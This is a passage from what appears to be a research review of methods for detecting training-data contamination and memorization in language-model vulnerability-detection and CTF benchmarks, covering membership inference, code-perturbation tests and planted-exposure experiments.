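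To keep such cases out, Shi and colleagues accepted a text as a non-member only if less than 20% of its 13-grams occurred in the training data. A vulnerable function would almost never qualify if its patched version was in the data. In the earlier example of a 300-word function with 20 inserted words, 96% of the vulnerable version's 13-grams also occur in the patched version. The modest AUCs of 0.59 and 0.64 therefore come from an easier task than telling whether a model has seen the vulnerable or the patched version of a function.

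A membership test can look much better than it is when members and non-members differ in age, because newer code uses newer libraries and names. This is probably why ReCaLL did so well in Li and colleagues' experiment. The code placed in front of each function came from 2024 or later, like the non-members, and its resemblance to them may have made them easier to predict. ReCaLL scored 0.53 on Shi and colleagues' matched pretraining text.

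Li and colleagues' CodeLlama results suggest a similar problem with the plain loss. The loss test reached its highest AUCs, about 0.65, on the two CodeLlama models, yet public documentation does not show that these models trained on either corpus. They may still have trained on the same functions from other sources. But the reference-model test, which is supposed to cancel out general predictability, scored 0.49 on the larger CodeLlama model, so the older functions may have been easier to predict.

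Mismatches between members and non-members can raise or lower a test's score, so a tester cannot correct for them by assuming that they always raise it. When Shi and colleagues built a second version of their benchmark without the matching, AUCs changed by up to 0.42. On a set of mathematical web pages, the AUC of the loss test rose by 0.29, while that of the zlib test fell by 0.31. Date is also difficult to control completely. Shi and colleagues matched their code samples on vocabulary and GitHub stars but not on date. A tester who uses vulnerabilities from after the training cutoff as non-members has the same difficulty, in addition to any effect that dates have on benchmark scores.

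### Comparing a vulnerable function with its patch

The natural test for a vulnerable-patched pair is to compare the likelihoods the model assigns to the two versions. Averaging over tokens makes the difference hard to see. Suppose a patch changes `i <= n` to `i < n` in a function of 300 tokens, and the model gives `<` a probability of 0.7 at that point and `<=` a probability of 0.2. If the probabilities of the other tokens stay the same, the log-likelihoods differ by 1.25 in total but by only 0.004 per token.

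In a real example from Wu and colleagues, a patch to Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, replaces the value `1` with the variable `right`. The loss, zlib, Min-K% and reference-model tests gave almost the same scores before and after the change. On the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, the reference-model test had an AUC of 0.99 for detecting whether StarCoder had trained on the repository, but 0.54 for detecting whether the patch had been in the training data. The 0.99 probably overstates how well the test works, because the unseen repositories were all newer than the training data. Still, the drop is consistent with the unchanged code largely determining the score.

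Using totals solves that problem but creates another for patches that insert code, since every additional token lowers the total. An inserted check of 20 tokens, with an average loss of 0.5, costs the patched version 10 points of log-likelihood even if the model has memorized the check fairly well. Subtracting the same comparison for a reference model removes some of this bias:

$$D = \left[\log p_M(\text{patched}) - \log p_M(\text{vulnerable})\right] - \left[\log p_R(\text{patched}) - \log p_R(\text{vulnerable})\right]$$

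If $D$ is positive, the model under test favors the patch more than the reference model does. It may have trained on the patch, or it may be better at predicting correct code in general, including a bounds check where one is needed. If $D$ is negative, the model may have trained on an old copy of the vulnerable function or on a lot of carelessly written code. Neither result shows whether the model can recognize that one version is dangerous.

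The comparison is more useful when a patch contains details that no programmer could work out from the code. For Zip Slip, a tester could compare the probability the model assigns to the developers' own error message with the probabilities of several equally natural messages that mean the same thing. Many patches, such as a change from `<=` to `<`, contain no such detail to compare.

### BenchGuard

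*BenchGuard* (Mahmud, Rawajfih and colleagues, 2026) addresses contamination in vulnerability classification, where training and test records often come from the same public databases. The first of its framework's two layers assigns weights to the training data using near-duplicate detection, a boilerplate filter and a similarity score. The second applies statistical tests to a model's answers to find results that genuine reasoning would be unlikely to produce at the observed accuracy.

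In five experiments, overlap between training and test records raised scores, but the gain disappeared on test records without overlap. Those records are a good control, because if the extra training records had made the model better at recognizing vulnerabilities in general, its scores on them should have improved too. A further experiment used deliberately injected overlapping records to separate the score inflation into two mechanisms.

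The paper's most prominent result is that a classical machine-learning pipeline with properly managed data beat an ensemble of five neural encoders by more than 13 percentage points. Because this compares two kinds of system, it doesn't measure how much contamination raises a score. BenchGuard also has a different purpose from the membership tests above. Its weighting layer helps people who train their own classifier and can inspect the data, but an outsider can't use it to find out whether a commercial model was trained on a particular CVE entry.

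### Testing models that hide their probabilities

Testers can rarely obtain a closed model's probabilities for a text of their choice, which is why *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* left closed models out. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keep Evaluation Fair* that OpenAI and Google provide log-probabilities through their programming interfaces, but only for the tokens the model generates. A tester can therefore learn the probability the model assigned to its own patch, but not the probability it would assign to the developers' patch.

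Zhao and colleagues work with this limited access by training a shadow model, an open model that stands in for the closed one. They fine-tune it on half of the samples they take from a coding benchmark, so they know which samples it has seen. They then train a classifier to separate seen from unseen samples using features of the shadow model's answers, including their similarity to the official solution, their perplexity and whether they pass the benchmark's tests. They run this classifier on the answers of the model under investigation. It flagged more than 65% of 108 programming problems known to have been in StarCoder's training data. How strong this evidence is depends on how many unseen problems the classifier would also flag.

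Using test results is a drawback when measuring score inflation. A model that repairs a vulnerability by careful analysis also passes the tests, and the classifier may count its success as a sign of contamination. Removing the flagged items would then lower a capable model's score even if it had memorized nothing.

Contamination detection via output distribution (CDD) needs only text. The tester asks for one answer $s_0$ under greedy decoding and then $n$ more with random sampling, usually 50. If the model has memorized the answer, the samples should be nearly identical. CDD measures this as the share of samples that are close to the greedy answer:

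$$\text{Peak}(M; x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I\left(\text{ED}(s_i, s_0) \le \alpha \cdot l\right)$$

ED is the edit distance, the smallest number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one answer into the other. The variable $l$ is the length of the longest answer, capped at 100 tokens, and $\alpha$ is normally 0.05, so the limit is five edits when $l$ is 100. If 20 of 50 samples are within the limit, the score is 0.4.

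*No Memorization, No Detection* (Sela, 2026) tested CDD on small Pythia models of 70 to 410 million parameters. Sela fine-tuned them on two sets of mathematics problems and on HumanEval, a set of Python tasks, and added test items to the training data once, five times or ten times. With the largest model, CDD was above chance (more than 55% correct) in only seven of the 27 conditions, compared with 26 for the loss test and 25 for Min-K%. When test items appeared once per pass through the training data, CDD was never more than 53% correct. On HumanEval, with ten copies of each test item and all the model's weights trained, CDD was right 72% of the time and both likelihood methods were right every time.

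The difference arises because a model can learn from a text without giving the same answer each time. After light fine-tuning on ten copies of a problem, the largest model still gave a different wrong solution on every attempt, although its loss on the problem had fallen. CDD detects only the later stage, when the answers have become nearly the same. Sela warns against applying his results to larger models, and the original CDD study reported good results at 7 billion parameters. But in Shi and colleagues' tests on OLMo 2, with up to 32 billion parameters, CDD averaged only 0.52.

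The near-perfect results of the likelihood methods in Sela's experiment don't show that they work on ordinary pretraining data. His models had just been trained for several passes on a few hundred examples. A patch that appears once among trillions of training tokens has a much weaker effect on the model, and the AUCs of about 0.6 were measured under those conditions.

CDD could also wrongly flag short security patches as memorized. If the obvious repair is one bounds check, a competent model may write it the same way 50 times without having seen the original patch. Low variety in a model's outputs is better evidence of memorization when there are many reasonable ways to write the answer.

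All of these tests are less reliable when the training data is a reworded version of the text being tested. In *DVD* (2026), Liang, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on reworded mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Scores on the original questions rose considerably, but the loss test, Min-K% and CDD became unreliable. Their alternative samples several answers and measures how much the probabilities of the least likely tokens vary between them, on the theory that a contaminated model sometimes reproduces memorized material and sometimes generates a new answer. It improved the AUC by up to 0.22 over the next best method. It needs only the probabilities of the model's own answers, so it could in principle run on some closed models. They did not test it on code, but it would be worth trying on vulnerabilities, since many advisories describe the same flaw in different words.

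*Repairing vulnerabilities without invisible hands. A differentiated replication study on LLMs* (2025) proposes asking models to review patches. If a model has memorized the developers' fix, it should accept that fix more reliably than it rejects plausible but wrong patches. The test doesn't require the model's output probabilities, but a model that is good at reviewing code would also accept the correct patch without having memorized it. A fairer test would compare several correct patches and check whether the model prefers the published one.

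Wu and colleagues' rare-word test also works on closed models. They found that every closed model they analysed had trained on all the repositories in two bug-fixing benchmarks, which is unsurprising because these are popular open-source projects. The test does not show whether a model trained on any particular patch.

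## Perturbation tests: changing code without changing the bug

A perturbation test measures whether a model's answer depends on familiar details, whereas completion probes and membership inference look for traces of training data in the model's output. The tester takes a known vulnerability, changes how the code looks but not how it behaves, and gives the model both versions. If the model finds the flaw in the original but misses it in the variant, it may have recognized the original without analysing it.

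The method needs no access to training data or token probabilities, so it works on closed models too. But a model can fail on the variant for reasons unrelated to memory. Other researchers use the same edits to measure understanding. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026), for example, treats a stable score as a sign that a model has learned what causes a flaw. An unstable score alone therefore doesn't show whether the cause is memorization or poor understanding.

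### Disguising Zip Slip

In simplified form, the vulnerable method in zt-zip looks like this:

```java
void process(InputStream in, ZipEntry zipEntry) throws IOException {
    File file = new File(outputDir, zipEntry.getName());
    copy(in, file);
}
```

A tester who renames everything that belongs to the project might get this:

```java
void handle(InputStream source, ZipEntry item) throws IOException {
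    File target = new File(baseFolder, item.getName());
    transfer(source, target);
}
```

Both versions write an entry named `../../tmp/evil.sh` outside the output directory. `InputStream`, `ZipEntry` and `getName` have to stay because they belong to Java's standard library, so a model can still identify the code as unpacking an archive. The tester also has to remove the source file's path if the test item includes it, because the path identifies the library.

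The choice of new names also matters. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to pick synonyms, so that `total` might become `result`. *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (Wen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used `v0`, `v1` and so on in one version. Meaningless names remove the familiar text, but they also remove information that a careful reader would use. A name like `safeExtract` would go further and mislead the model.

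Stronger edits have more side effects:

| Edit | Example for Zip Slip | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | `process` becomes `handle` | Hides what the code is for |
| Comments | A remark about an unrelated image format | Distracts the model |
| Dead code | An `if` block whose condition is never true | Makes the code longer |
| Restructuring | A `while` loop in place of the `for` loop over the entries | Makes the style less common |
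| Obfuscation | Encrypted strings, compressed code | Forces the model to decode the program first |

### Checking that the flaw survives

If an edit accidentally removes the flaw, the tester will mark a model wrong for correctly calling the variant safe. Compiling the variant and running the project's tests catches many mistakes, but ordinary tests mostly cover normal use. Suppose a rewritten `process` method kept only the last part of each entry's name. It would still unpack simple archives correctly, but it would no longer be vulnerable to Zip Slip. A better check is to unpack a malicious archive with every variant and confirm that the vulnerable versions still write the file outside the directory and the patched ones still block it.

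Checking that an edit has preserved the bug is simple for capture-the-flag challenges, because the official solution either recovers the flag or doesn't. It is harder for real vulnerabilities, which often depend on long chains of function calls and on how the project is built, so an automatic edit could alter them unnoticed. *Beyond True or False* (2026), which examines how models justify their vulnerability reports, therefore applied 26 kinds of edit to Juliet, a collection of small artificial test programs, rather than to code from real CVE entries. A compiler and a human reader could check the edited Juliet programs, but results on artificial programs are weak evidence of whether a model remembers real security patches.

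An exploit can also stop working although the flaw is still there. In C, an added variable may move a buffer in memory, so an attack input built for the old layout misses its target. Inserted code also shifts every line below it, which is a problem for tests that score models by line number. *RustMizan* handles this by placing a marker before each vulnerable line and moving it along with the code.

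### Evolve-CTF: 24 versions of each challenge

Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, built a tool, Evolve-CTF, that generates variants of challenges written in Python. They applied it to two challenges from Cybench and 14 from InterCode, which are public collections for testing language models. Most of these challenges are easy. In one, the player only has to change the program so that it prints a piece of code instead of running it. In Dynastic, from Cybench, a short program encrypts a message by shifting each letter according to its position, and the player has to reverse the shift.

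The tool can insert useless loops, conditionals, functions or comments, or a mixture of all four. With the unchanged program, that makes six versions. Each comes with and without renamed identifiers, and with and without obfuscation, so every challenge has 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions. Honarvar and colleagues obfuscated the code with PyObfuscator, a separate program that renames all identifiers, encrypts strings and compresses the code. They ran the official solutions on the variants to confirm that players could still solve them.

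They tested 13 configurations of nine models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, some of them with both normal and high reasoning settings. The models worked as agents that could run shell commands and Python scripts. Each configuration tried each version five times, with up to three guesses at the flag and 200,000 tokens per run. Every percentage in this table therefore rests on 16 × 13 × 5 = 1,040 runs:

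| Inserted code | No other change | Renamed | Obfuscated | Renamed and obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 97.3% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Comments | 97.0% | 96.1% | 28.8% | 27.4% |
| Conditionals | 95.1% | 91.0% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Functions | 94.3% | 89.4% | 24.4% | 23.6% |
| Loops | 88.5% | 81.2% | 24.6% | 25.1% |
| All four | 64.0% | 55.7% | 24.7% | 24.2% |

Renaming alone lowered scores by less than one point, so these models did not need the original names. Inserting one type of useless code lowered scores by 1 to 10 points, and inserting a mixture lowered them by 34. The tool limited the mixture's insertions to keep the program's growth about the same as with a single type, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. With the mixture, the models had to separate several kinds of useless code, some of it nested inside other useless code, from the few lines that mattered.

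The table understates how hard the obfuscated versions were. In three of the challenges, the player gets the flag just by running the supplied script, and the models did this no matter how heavily the code was obfuscated. If they solved these three every time, their success rate on the other 13 after obfuscation was only about 12%.

Most of this loss seems to come from added work. Of all failed runs, 97.9% ended because the model ran out of tokens, and only 1.1% because it submitted three wrong flags. On the versions with all four insertions, the models made nearly twice as many tool calls as on the originals, many of them to search for keywords and print the surrounding lines. In one run on obfuscated code that Honarvar and colleagues examined, a DeepSeek model quickly saw that the code was compressed, but a syntax error in its decompression script led it to try several wrong approaches.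 It eventually wrote a correct script but had too few tokens left to finish. A larger token budget might have turned some of these failures into successes, but it would not have helped if the model had lost its only source for the answer.

The high scores after renaming don't rule out memorization either. A writeup of Dynastic would explain in words that each letter has to move back by its position, and a model that remembers this explanation can apply it whatever the variables are called. The flag also stays the same in all 24 versions, so a model that recognized the challenge from its description could submit a remembered flag without reading the code. The low scores after obfuscation suggest that models rarely did this.

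The choice of challenges limits what the experiment can show. Honarvar and colleagues started with 18 Cybench and 20 InterCode challenges that have Python solutions, and kept only those that earlier models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, could solve reliably. Two from Cybench and 19 from InterCode passed. They then dropped several InterCode challenges whose files contained deliberate syntax errors or whose official solutions had problems. Selecting solvable challenges makes sense for a robustness test, since making a challenge harder reveals nothing if models already can't solve it, but the 98% on the originals is largely a result of that selection.

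The selection has a serious drawback for measuring memorization. Memory should raise scores most on problems that a model can't solve by analysis, but nearly all the remaining challenges are simple enough to solve by reading the code. A model may have memorized all of them without scoring any higher. The earlier models almost never solved the 16 rejected Cybench challenges within the token limit, although these were just as public. If the models had read solutions to these challenges, that was rarely enough for them to succeed.

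### When obfuscation helps

Such edits have less consistent effects on vulnerability detection. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, collected 565 vulnerable files in Solidity (a language for blockchain programs), C, C++ and Python. They rewrote each file in 12 ways, from plain renaming to virtualization, which translates a program into an invented instruction set and adds an interpreter to run it. They then asked 15 models to find the flaw. They counted an answer as correct if it named the right type of vulnerability, even if it also named wrong ones.

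The average score often changed little, but many individual answers changed. Models found the flaw in the original but missed it in the variant in 7.5% (Python) to 10.7% (Solidity) of comparisons, and the reverse happened in another 6.4% to 8.1%. In C, the models identified only about 15% of the flaws in the original files on average. They lost a flaw in 8.4% of all C comparisons, which means they lost more than half of their correct answers after a typical rewrite, while new correct answers appeared in 7.1% of comparisons.

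Memorization can't easily explain the gains. Li and colleagues suggest that some edits remove misleading cues, such as a reassuring comment, and so direct the model's attention to the code. A model could also score higher just by reporting vulnerabilities more often, because every file was vulnerable and false alarms weren't penalized. On the C files, Qwen2.5-14B reported some vulnerability in 39% of the originals and 80% of the renamed versions. The share for which it named the right type rose from 8% to 17%. About a fifth of its reports named the right type in both cases, so it was probably just reporting more vulnerabilities.

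Virtualization was the most effective change, hiding flaws in C and C++ code about 80% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's score on the C files, for example, fell from 29% to 5%. But a virtualized program is far harder for anyone to read. GPT-4o also wrote all the variants, and it is hard to translate a program into an invented instruction set without disturbing a subtle memory error. If GPT-4o removed a flaw by mistake, the model under test was right not to report it.

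### Models also fail on code they have never seen

The best-known result comes from Ullah and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*. Edits such as renaming functions and variables or adding library functions led to wrong answers in 26% of cases for Google's PaLM2 and 17% for GPT-4. These figures include deliberately misleading edits, such as naming an unsafe function `non_vulnerable`, though people often cite them as the effect of trivial edits. The seven edits that Ullah and colleagues call trivial, such as extra spaces, random names and unreachable code, made a correct GPT-4 answer wrong in only 12 of 252 comparisons, all with the same one of three prompts.

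Ullah and colleagues wrote the original programs for the test, so the models could not have memorized them. Irrelevant changes to the code still altered the models' answers. A model can therefore be fragile in this way without any memory of the test item.

Newer models are less fragile, at least on short programs. Wen and colleagues had seven models translate small functions from four languages into Python, before and after five kinds of obfuscation, including renaming and dead code:

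| Model | Original code | Obfuscated code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.9% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 88.3% | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 76.5% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 71.8% | 59.6% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.1% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | 53.9% | 67.2% |
| CodeLlama-70B | 16.8% | 15.2% |

A stable score doesn't rule out memorization. The functions come from HumanEval, whose Python solutions are public, so a model that recognizes the problem behind the disguised code could write the Python solution from memory and get full marks for the translation.

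Testers probably can't predict a model's fragility from its ordinary score and subtract it. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, compared six language models and a smaller specialized one on vulnerability detection and found little correlation between accuracy on unmodified code and robustness.

Added code can also lower a score by making the input longer. Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025), in *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, moved the same vulnerable lines to different positions in files of different sizes. The models they tested, including GPT-4o, tended to miss flaws near the end of long files. Splitting the files into pieces of a suitable size raised recall by more than 37% on average. A tester who inserts 200 lines of dead code above a flaw may therefore mistake this effect for a sign that the model had memorized the original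 code.

### Familiar bugs lose more

De Koning and colleagues tried to distinguish memorization from sensitivity to code changes by comparing older and newer bugs. They applied nine natural-looking edits, such as replacing names with synonyms and `for` loops with `while` loops, to the ordinary Java bugs in Defects4J and the newer GitBug-Java, which dates from 2023. Each model had ten attempts at each original and edited bug, and a repair counted as correct if it passed the project's tests.

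All seven models did worse on the edited version of Defects4J. The average loss ranged from 4.0 points for GPT-4o to 16.0 for Llama 3.1 8B. The GitBug-Java results cover only three models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did slightly better on the edited code, by 0.3 and 1.8 points, while GPT-4o-mini lost 8.7. The training cutoffs of these models fall in about October and November 2023, so some GitBug-Java fixes could have been in their training data. The two collections may therefore differ less in exposure than this comparison requires.

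The selection of bugs exaggerates the losses. The test included only bugs that a model had repaired at least once in their original form, with no such condition for the edited form. Suppose a model repairs each of a group of bugs in 5% of attempts, and the edit makes no difference. In ten attempts, it will repair about 40% of these bugs at least once. Those bugs will have an average success rate of 12.5% in the attempts that led to their selection, but only 5% in ten attempts on the edited form, so the score will appear to fall by 7.5 points. StarCoder2's drop, from 13.9% to 6.1%, is about this size. The distortion is probably much smaller for a strong model such as Claude, which repaired its selected bugs 77% of the time. It also can't explain why scores stayed stable on GitBug-Java, where bugs were selected the same way.

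Their second comparison sorted the Defects4J bugs into five groups by how familiar the original file was to each of the four open models, measured by negative log-likelihood. Every model's performance dropped most on the most familiar group, as expected if the edits disrupted memorized code. But for three of the four, the drop grew again on the least familiar code, which looks like fragility because memory is an unlikely cause there. Within the more familiar half of the bugs, the correlation between familiarity and performance drop was modest, between 0.17 and 0.40 depending on the model, and it was not statistically significant for StarCoder2.

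### Subtracting the effect of the edit itself

The way to separate the two effects is to give the same edits to a model that has never seen the test items. Its loss shows how much harder the edits make the task. If $S_E$ is the score of an exposed model and $S_U$ that of an unexposed one, the quantity of interest is a difference in differences:

$$\text{DiD} = \left(S_E^{\text{variant}} - S_E^{\text{original}}\right) - \left(S_U^{\text{variant}} - S_U^{\text{original}}\right)$$

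Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the two models are identical except that one was trained on the test items:

| | Original code | Edited code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed model | 70% | 52% | −18 points |
| Unexposed model | 50% | 43% | −7 points |
| Difference | 20 points | 9 points | −11 points |

The exposed model loses 18 points on the edits and the unexposed model loses 7, which leaves a difference of 11 points that could be due to memorization. A tester with only the exposed model might attribute all 18 to memorization. A difference near zero would mean that the edits lowered both models' scores about equally.

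The 11-point difference in differences understates the full score inflation. Exposure raised scores by 20 points on the original code and by 9 points after the edit. Those 9 points could come from things that renaming and restructuring don't change, such as the remembered idea behind an exploit. The difference in differences measures only the part of the benefit that depends on the surface of the code.

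The calculation assumes that both models would have lost the same number of points without exposure, which is uncertain when they start from different scores. The unexposed model kept 86% of its original score. If fragility reduces scores proportionally, the exposed model would have fallen from 70% to about 60% anyway, and memory would explain only 8 points of its drop. Scores near 0% or 100% make the problem worse, because a model that solves 3% of the originals can't lose 7 points.

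For a commercial model, testers can instead compare exposed and unexposed items. The results of De Koning and colleagues allow a rough comparison, with Defects4J as the exposed set and GitBug-Java as the unexposed one. The difference is −5.2 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and −5.8 for GPT-4o, which fits a modest effect of memorization, but +2.9 for GPT-4o-mini, which is the opposite direction. The GitBug-Java averages cover only 37, 17 and 15 bugs respectively, and GPT-4o's success rate on one of its 17 fell from 90% to 50%, which alone shifts its average by more than 2 points. The two collections also differ in difficulty and coding style, so the comparison is suggestive at best. *RustMizan* avoids these differences by training open models on its test items and then applying the edits.

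## Planting known answers in training and measuring the gain

The surest way to measure how exposure affects a test score is to cause the exposure deliberately. Researchers train one copy of a model on the test items, so they know it has seen them, and then give the same test to that copy and to one they left alone.

Only part of the difference between the two scores comes from memorization, because training on vulnerabilities also teaches a model the answer format, how often the right answer is "vulnerable", and perhaps something about finding flaws. A careful experiment therefore needs a second comparison, using either items the trained copy has not seen or disguised versions of items it has seen.

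### RustMizan: training on the whole test

*RustMizan* uses 42 real memory-safety flaws in Rust packages. For most of them, the research team made versions of the vulnerable code in several sizes, from the whole package to a single function, and did the same with the patched code where a patch existed. The resulting 173 programs all compile. For each program, a model has to decide whether it is vulnerable, name the CWE, and list the vulnerable functions and lines.

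For the planting experiment, the team took three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B) and fine-tuned a copy of each, which means that they continued the training of a finished model. The copies went through the original programs and their answers ten times. Since the same flaw appears at up to three sizes, a copy could see it 30 times. The team then tested the original models and the trained copies on four versions of the benchmark:

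- Vanilla is the original code, which the copies had trained on.
- Benign has new formatting, rewritten loops, swapped `if` and `else` branches, neutral comments and helper functions, and meaningless names near the flaw.
- Malignant adds false reassurance, such as comments calling the code safe and function names like `safe_fn_1`.
- Rust-Specific relies mainly on features of the language. It reorders imports, for example, or wraps harmless statements in blocks marked `unsafe`.

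The tool also strips the original comments from every version except Vanilla, because some of them name the CVE.

On yes-or-no detection, the original models scored about 50% on Vanilla, and the trained copies scored 81% (Llama), 95% (Qwen3) and 100% (Qwen2.5-Coder). F1 for naming the exact lines rose by 47 to 72 points. The function-level scores show best how much of the gain survived each set of edits:

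| F1 for naming the vulnerable functions | Vanilla | Benign | Malignant | Rust-Specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 1.8 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained copy | 50.0 | 18.2 | 20.3 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, original | 11.7 | 13.2 | 8.4 | 15.5 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained copy | 71.6 | 67.4 | 61.4 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, original | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, trained copy | 82.1 | 61.4 | 50.0 | 82.0 |

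The team concludes that the Benign and Malignant edits effectively suppress the inflation from contamination. This is true for line numbers, where the edits lowered the trained copies' F1 by 44 to 77 points, removing most of the gain. It is much less true for functions, where Qwen3's copy beat the original by 60 points on Vanilla and still by 54 on Benign. In detection, both Qwen copies scored between 96% and 100% on Malignant and Rust-Specific, while the original models scored 50% or less. Only Llama's copy lost its detection advantage on these two versions.

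Line scores probably collapsed because both Benign and Malignant insert comments and blocks of code next to the vulnerable lines, which changes their line numbers. A memorized line number is then wrong even if the model recognizes the program. The same models could still name the function, although the tool had renamed many of the functions near the flaws. Apparently they recognized the altered code and copied the new name from the file. The edits may also have helped them a little, since odd names and comments cluster around the flaw, but the original Qwen models gained almost nothing from this clue.

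The experiment did not test the copies on unseen flaws, so some of the gain could be real skill. That share is probably small, because much stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4, scored only 56% to 65% in detection on the same programs. A 7-billion-parameter model is unlikely to reach 100% by analyzing them.

In the benchmark's test of the stronger models, the average line F1 of four of them was about 21 on Vanilla and changed by only half a point on Benign, and the team saw no sign of contamination in these averages. But the planted experiment shows that such edits mainly expose memorized line numbers. A model that had memorized only which function was vulnerable, or that a package had a known flaw, could do as well on Benign as on Vanilla. At least one model had memorized details of a published vulnerability. Given a program taken from the package smallvec, Gemini 3.1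 Pro named CVE-2018-20991, its advisory number, an affected version and a suspected line, although the prompt contained no advisory.

### Leaking part of a test set

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues measured the effect of leaking part or all of a test set into the training data. They fine-tuned CodeT5+, a small code model, on three public collections of C and C++ functions labelled as vulnerable or not (Devign, DiverseVul and PrimeVul). In further runs, they added 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the test set to the training data. Every run made ten passes over its training data.

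With a fifth of the test set leaked, F1 on the full test set rose by 0.08 to 0.11, and it kept rising almost in a straight line as they leaked more. A straight line is what one would expect if each leaked item improves the model's answer to that item and hardly affects the others. If $q$ is the leaked share and $g$ the gain on a leaked item, the gain on the whole test is roughly

$$\Delta \approx q \cdot g$$

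A gain of 0.08 to 0.11 at $q = 0.2$ implies that scores on the leaked items rose by about 0.40 to 0.55. This estimate is approximate because F1 is not a simple average over items. A modest change in a published score can therefore result from a very large effect on a few items.

Evertz and colleagues also checked how often security research runs this risk. They reviewed 72 papers on language models from eight leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024, with two reviewers for each paper. They judged data leakage to be present in 15 papers, partly present in 5 and likely in another 27, for a total of 47 papers (65%). Only ten of the 47 discussed the problem. "Likely" usually means that the test data was public before the cutoff of a model trained on web-scale data. The 65% therefore measures how often contamination was possible, and some of these papers may report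 scores that are not inflated.

Evertz and colleagues also searched for memorization in finished models and found none. They gave seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, the first halves of 100 commit messages and 100 functions from PrimeVul. No model completed any of them, even when a 75% overlap in words counted as a success. Evertz and colleagues see this as strong evidence that the models had not trained on PrimeVul data. The evidence is weaker than that, because a model can fail to complete text it was trained on. The test also doesn't check whether the models had memorized the labels, which were what raised the scores in the leakage experiment.

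### A null result on Linux kernel flaws

The main evidence against a large effect comes from Zibaeirad and Vieira's *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026). Their benchmark, CWE-Trace, has 834 samples, made up of the vulnerable and the patched code for 417 Linux kernel CVEs. They fine-tuned three models (Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1) on each of five public vulnerability datasets, producing 15 variants. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

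Nearly 60% of the test CVEs from before 2025 also appear in at least one of the training datasets, although nobody planted them there. Zibaeirad and Vieira compared how much fine-tuning helped on CVEs that were in the training data (seen) and on those that weren't (unseen), and found no consistent advantage for seen CVEs. When they tuned Qwen3-4B on the LineVul dataset, its accuracy rose by 33.2 points on seen CVEs and by 36.0 on unseen ones. DeepSeek-R1 got worse on both. Llama stayed about level on seen CVEs and got worse on unseen ones, as would happen with memorization, but they count this as part of the null result.

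#### Why the overlap may not have mattered

They attribute the result to the datasets' contents. When a commit fixes a flaw, automatic collection tools attach the CVE number to every function the commit changed, and most of these are harmless. For each function that caused a flaw, the training data contained about 51 functions labeled "safe" under the same CVE number. In all eight LineVul overlaps they verified, the vulnerable function appeared only in the dataset's held-out part, so training included only safe code for those CVEs. In MegaVul, an overlapping CVE often pointed to a different function in another part of the kernel. About 30% of the overlapping samples also had the wrong CWE label.

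From this, Zibaeirad and Vieira estimate that 84% of the nominally contaminated samples carried no usable signal, but their own counts give a lower figure. The estimate combines 88 samples with a wrong CWE label and 49 samples from LineVul, out of 281. Together these are at most 137 samples, or 49%. The mismatched functions in MegaVul might raise the share, but the calculation doesn't include them. A wrong CWE label also shouldn't prevent a model from remembering that a function is vulnerable.

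The explanation is a good reason not to treat a CVE number that appears in both the training data and the test as proof that the model saw the answer. But it also weakens the null result, because if the LineVul training data lacked the vulnerable functions, the comparison between +33.2 and +36.0 hardly tests the effect of exposure to them.

#### Models that give one answer to everything

The low scores are a further problem. No model or variant got more than 52.1% right overall, and most had a strong preference for one answer. These are some of the results for the older CVEs when the models got no hint about the type of flaw:

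| Model | Vulnerable samples flagged | Patched samples cleared | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 1.6% | 36.6% | 19% |
| Qwen3-4B, tuned on LineVul | 22.3% | 75.2% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 31.2% | 68.2% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned on VDISC | 90.4% | 7.3% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, tuned on LineVul | 0.3% | 98.4% | 49% |

If a model flags a share $p$ of all functions regardless of whether they are vulnerable, it gets $p$ of the vulnerable ones and $1-p$ of the patched ones right. With equal numbers of both, its accuracy is always

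$$\tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The tuned models in the table differ mainly in $p$. Memorization can raise the score on a pair only if it leads the model to give different answers for two nearly identical functions, and these models rarely gave different answers for any reason.

The 33-point gain also has little to do with security. The original Qwen3-4B declined to answer for 63% of the older samples, which the benchmark counts as errors. After tuning on LineVul, it answered 96% of the time. A model that learned only to guess would have gained about as much on both seen and clean CVEs.

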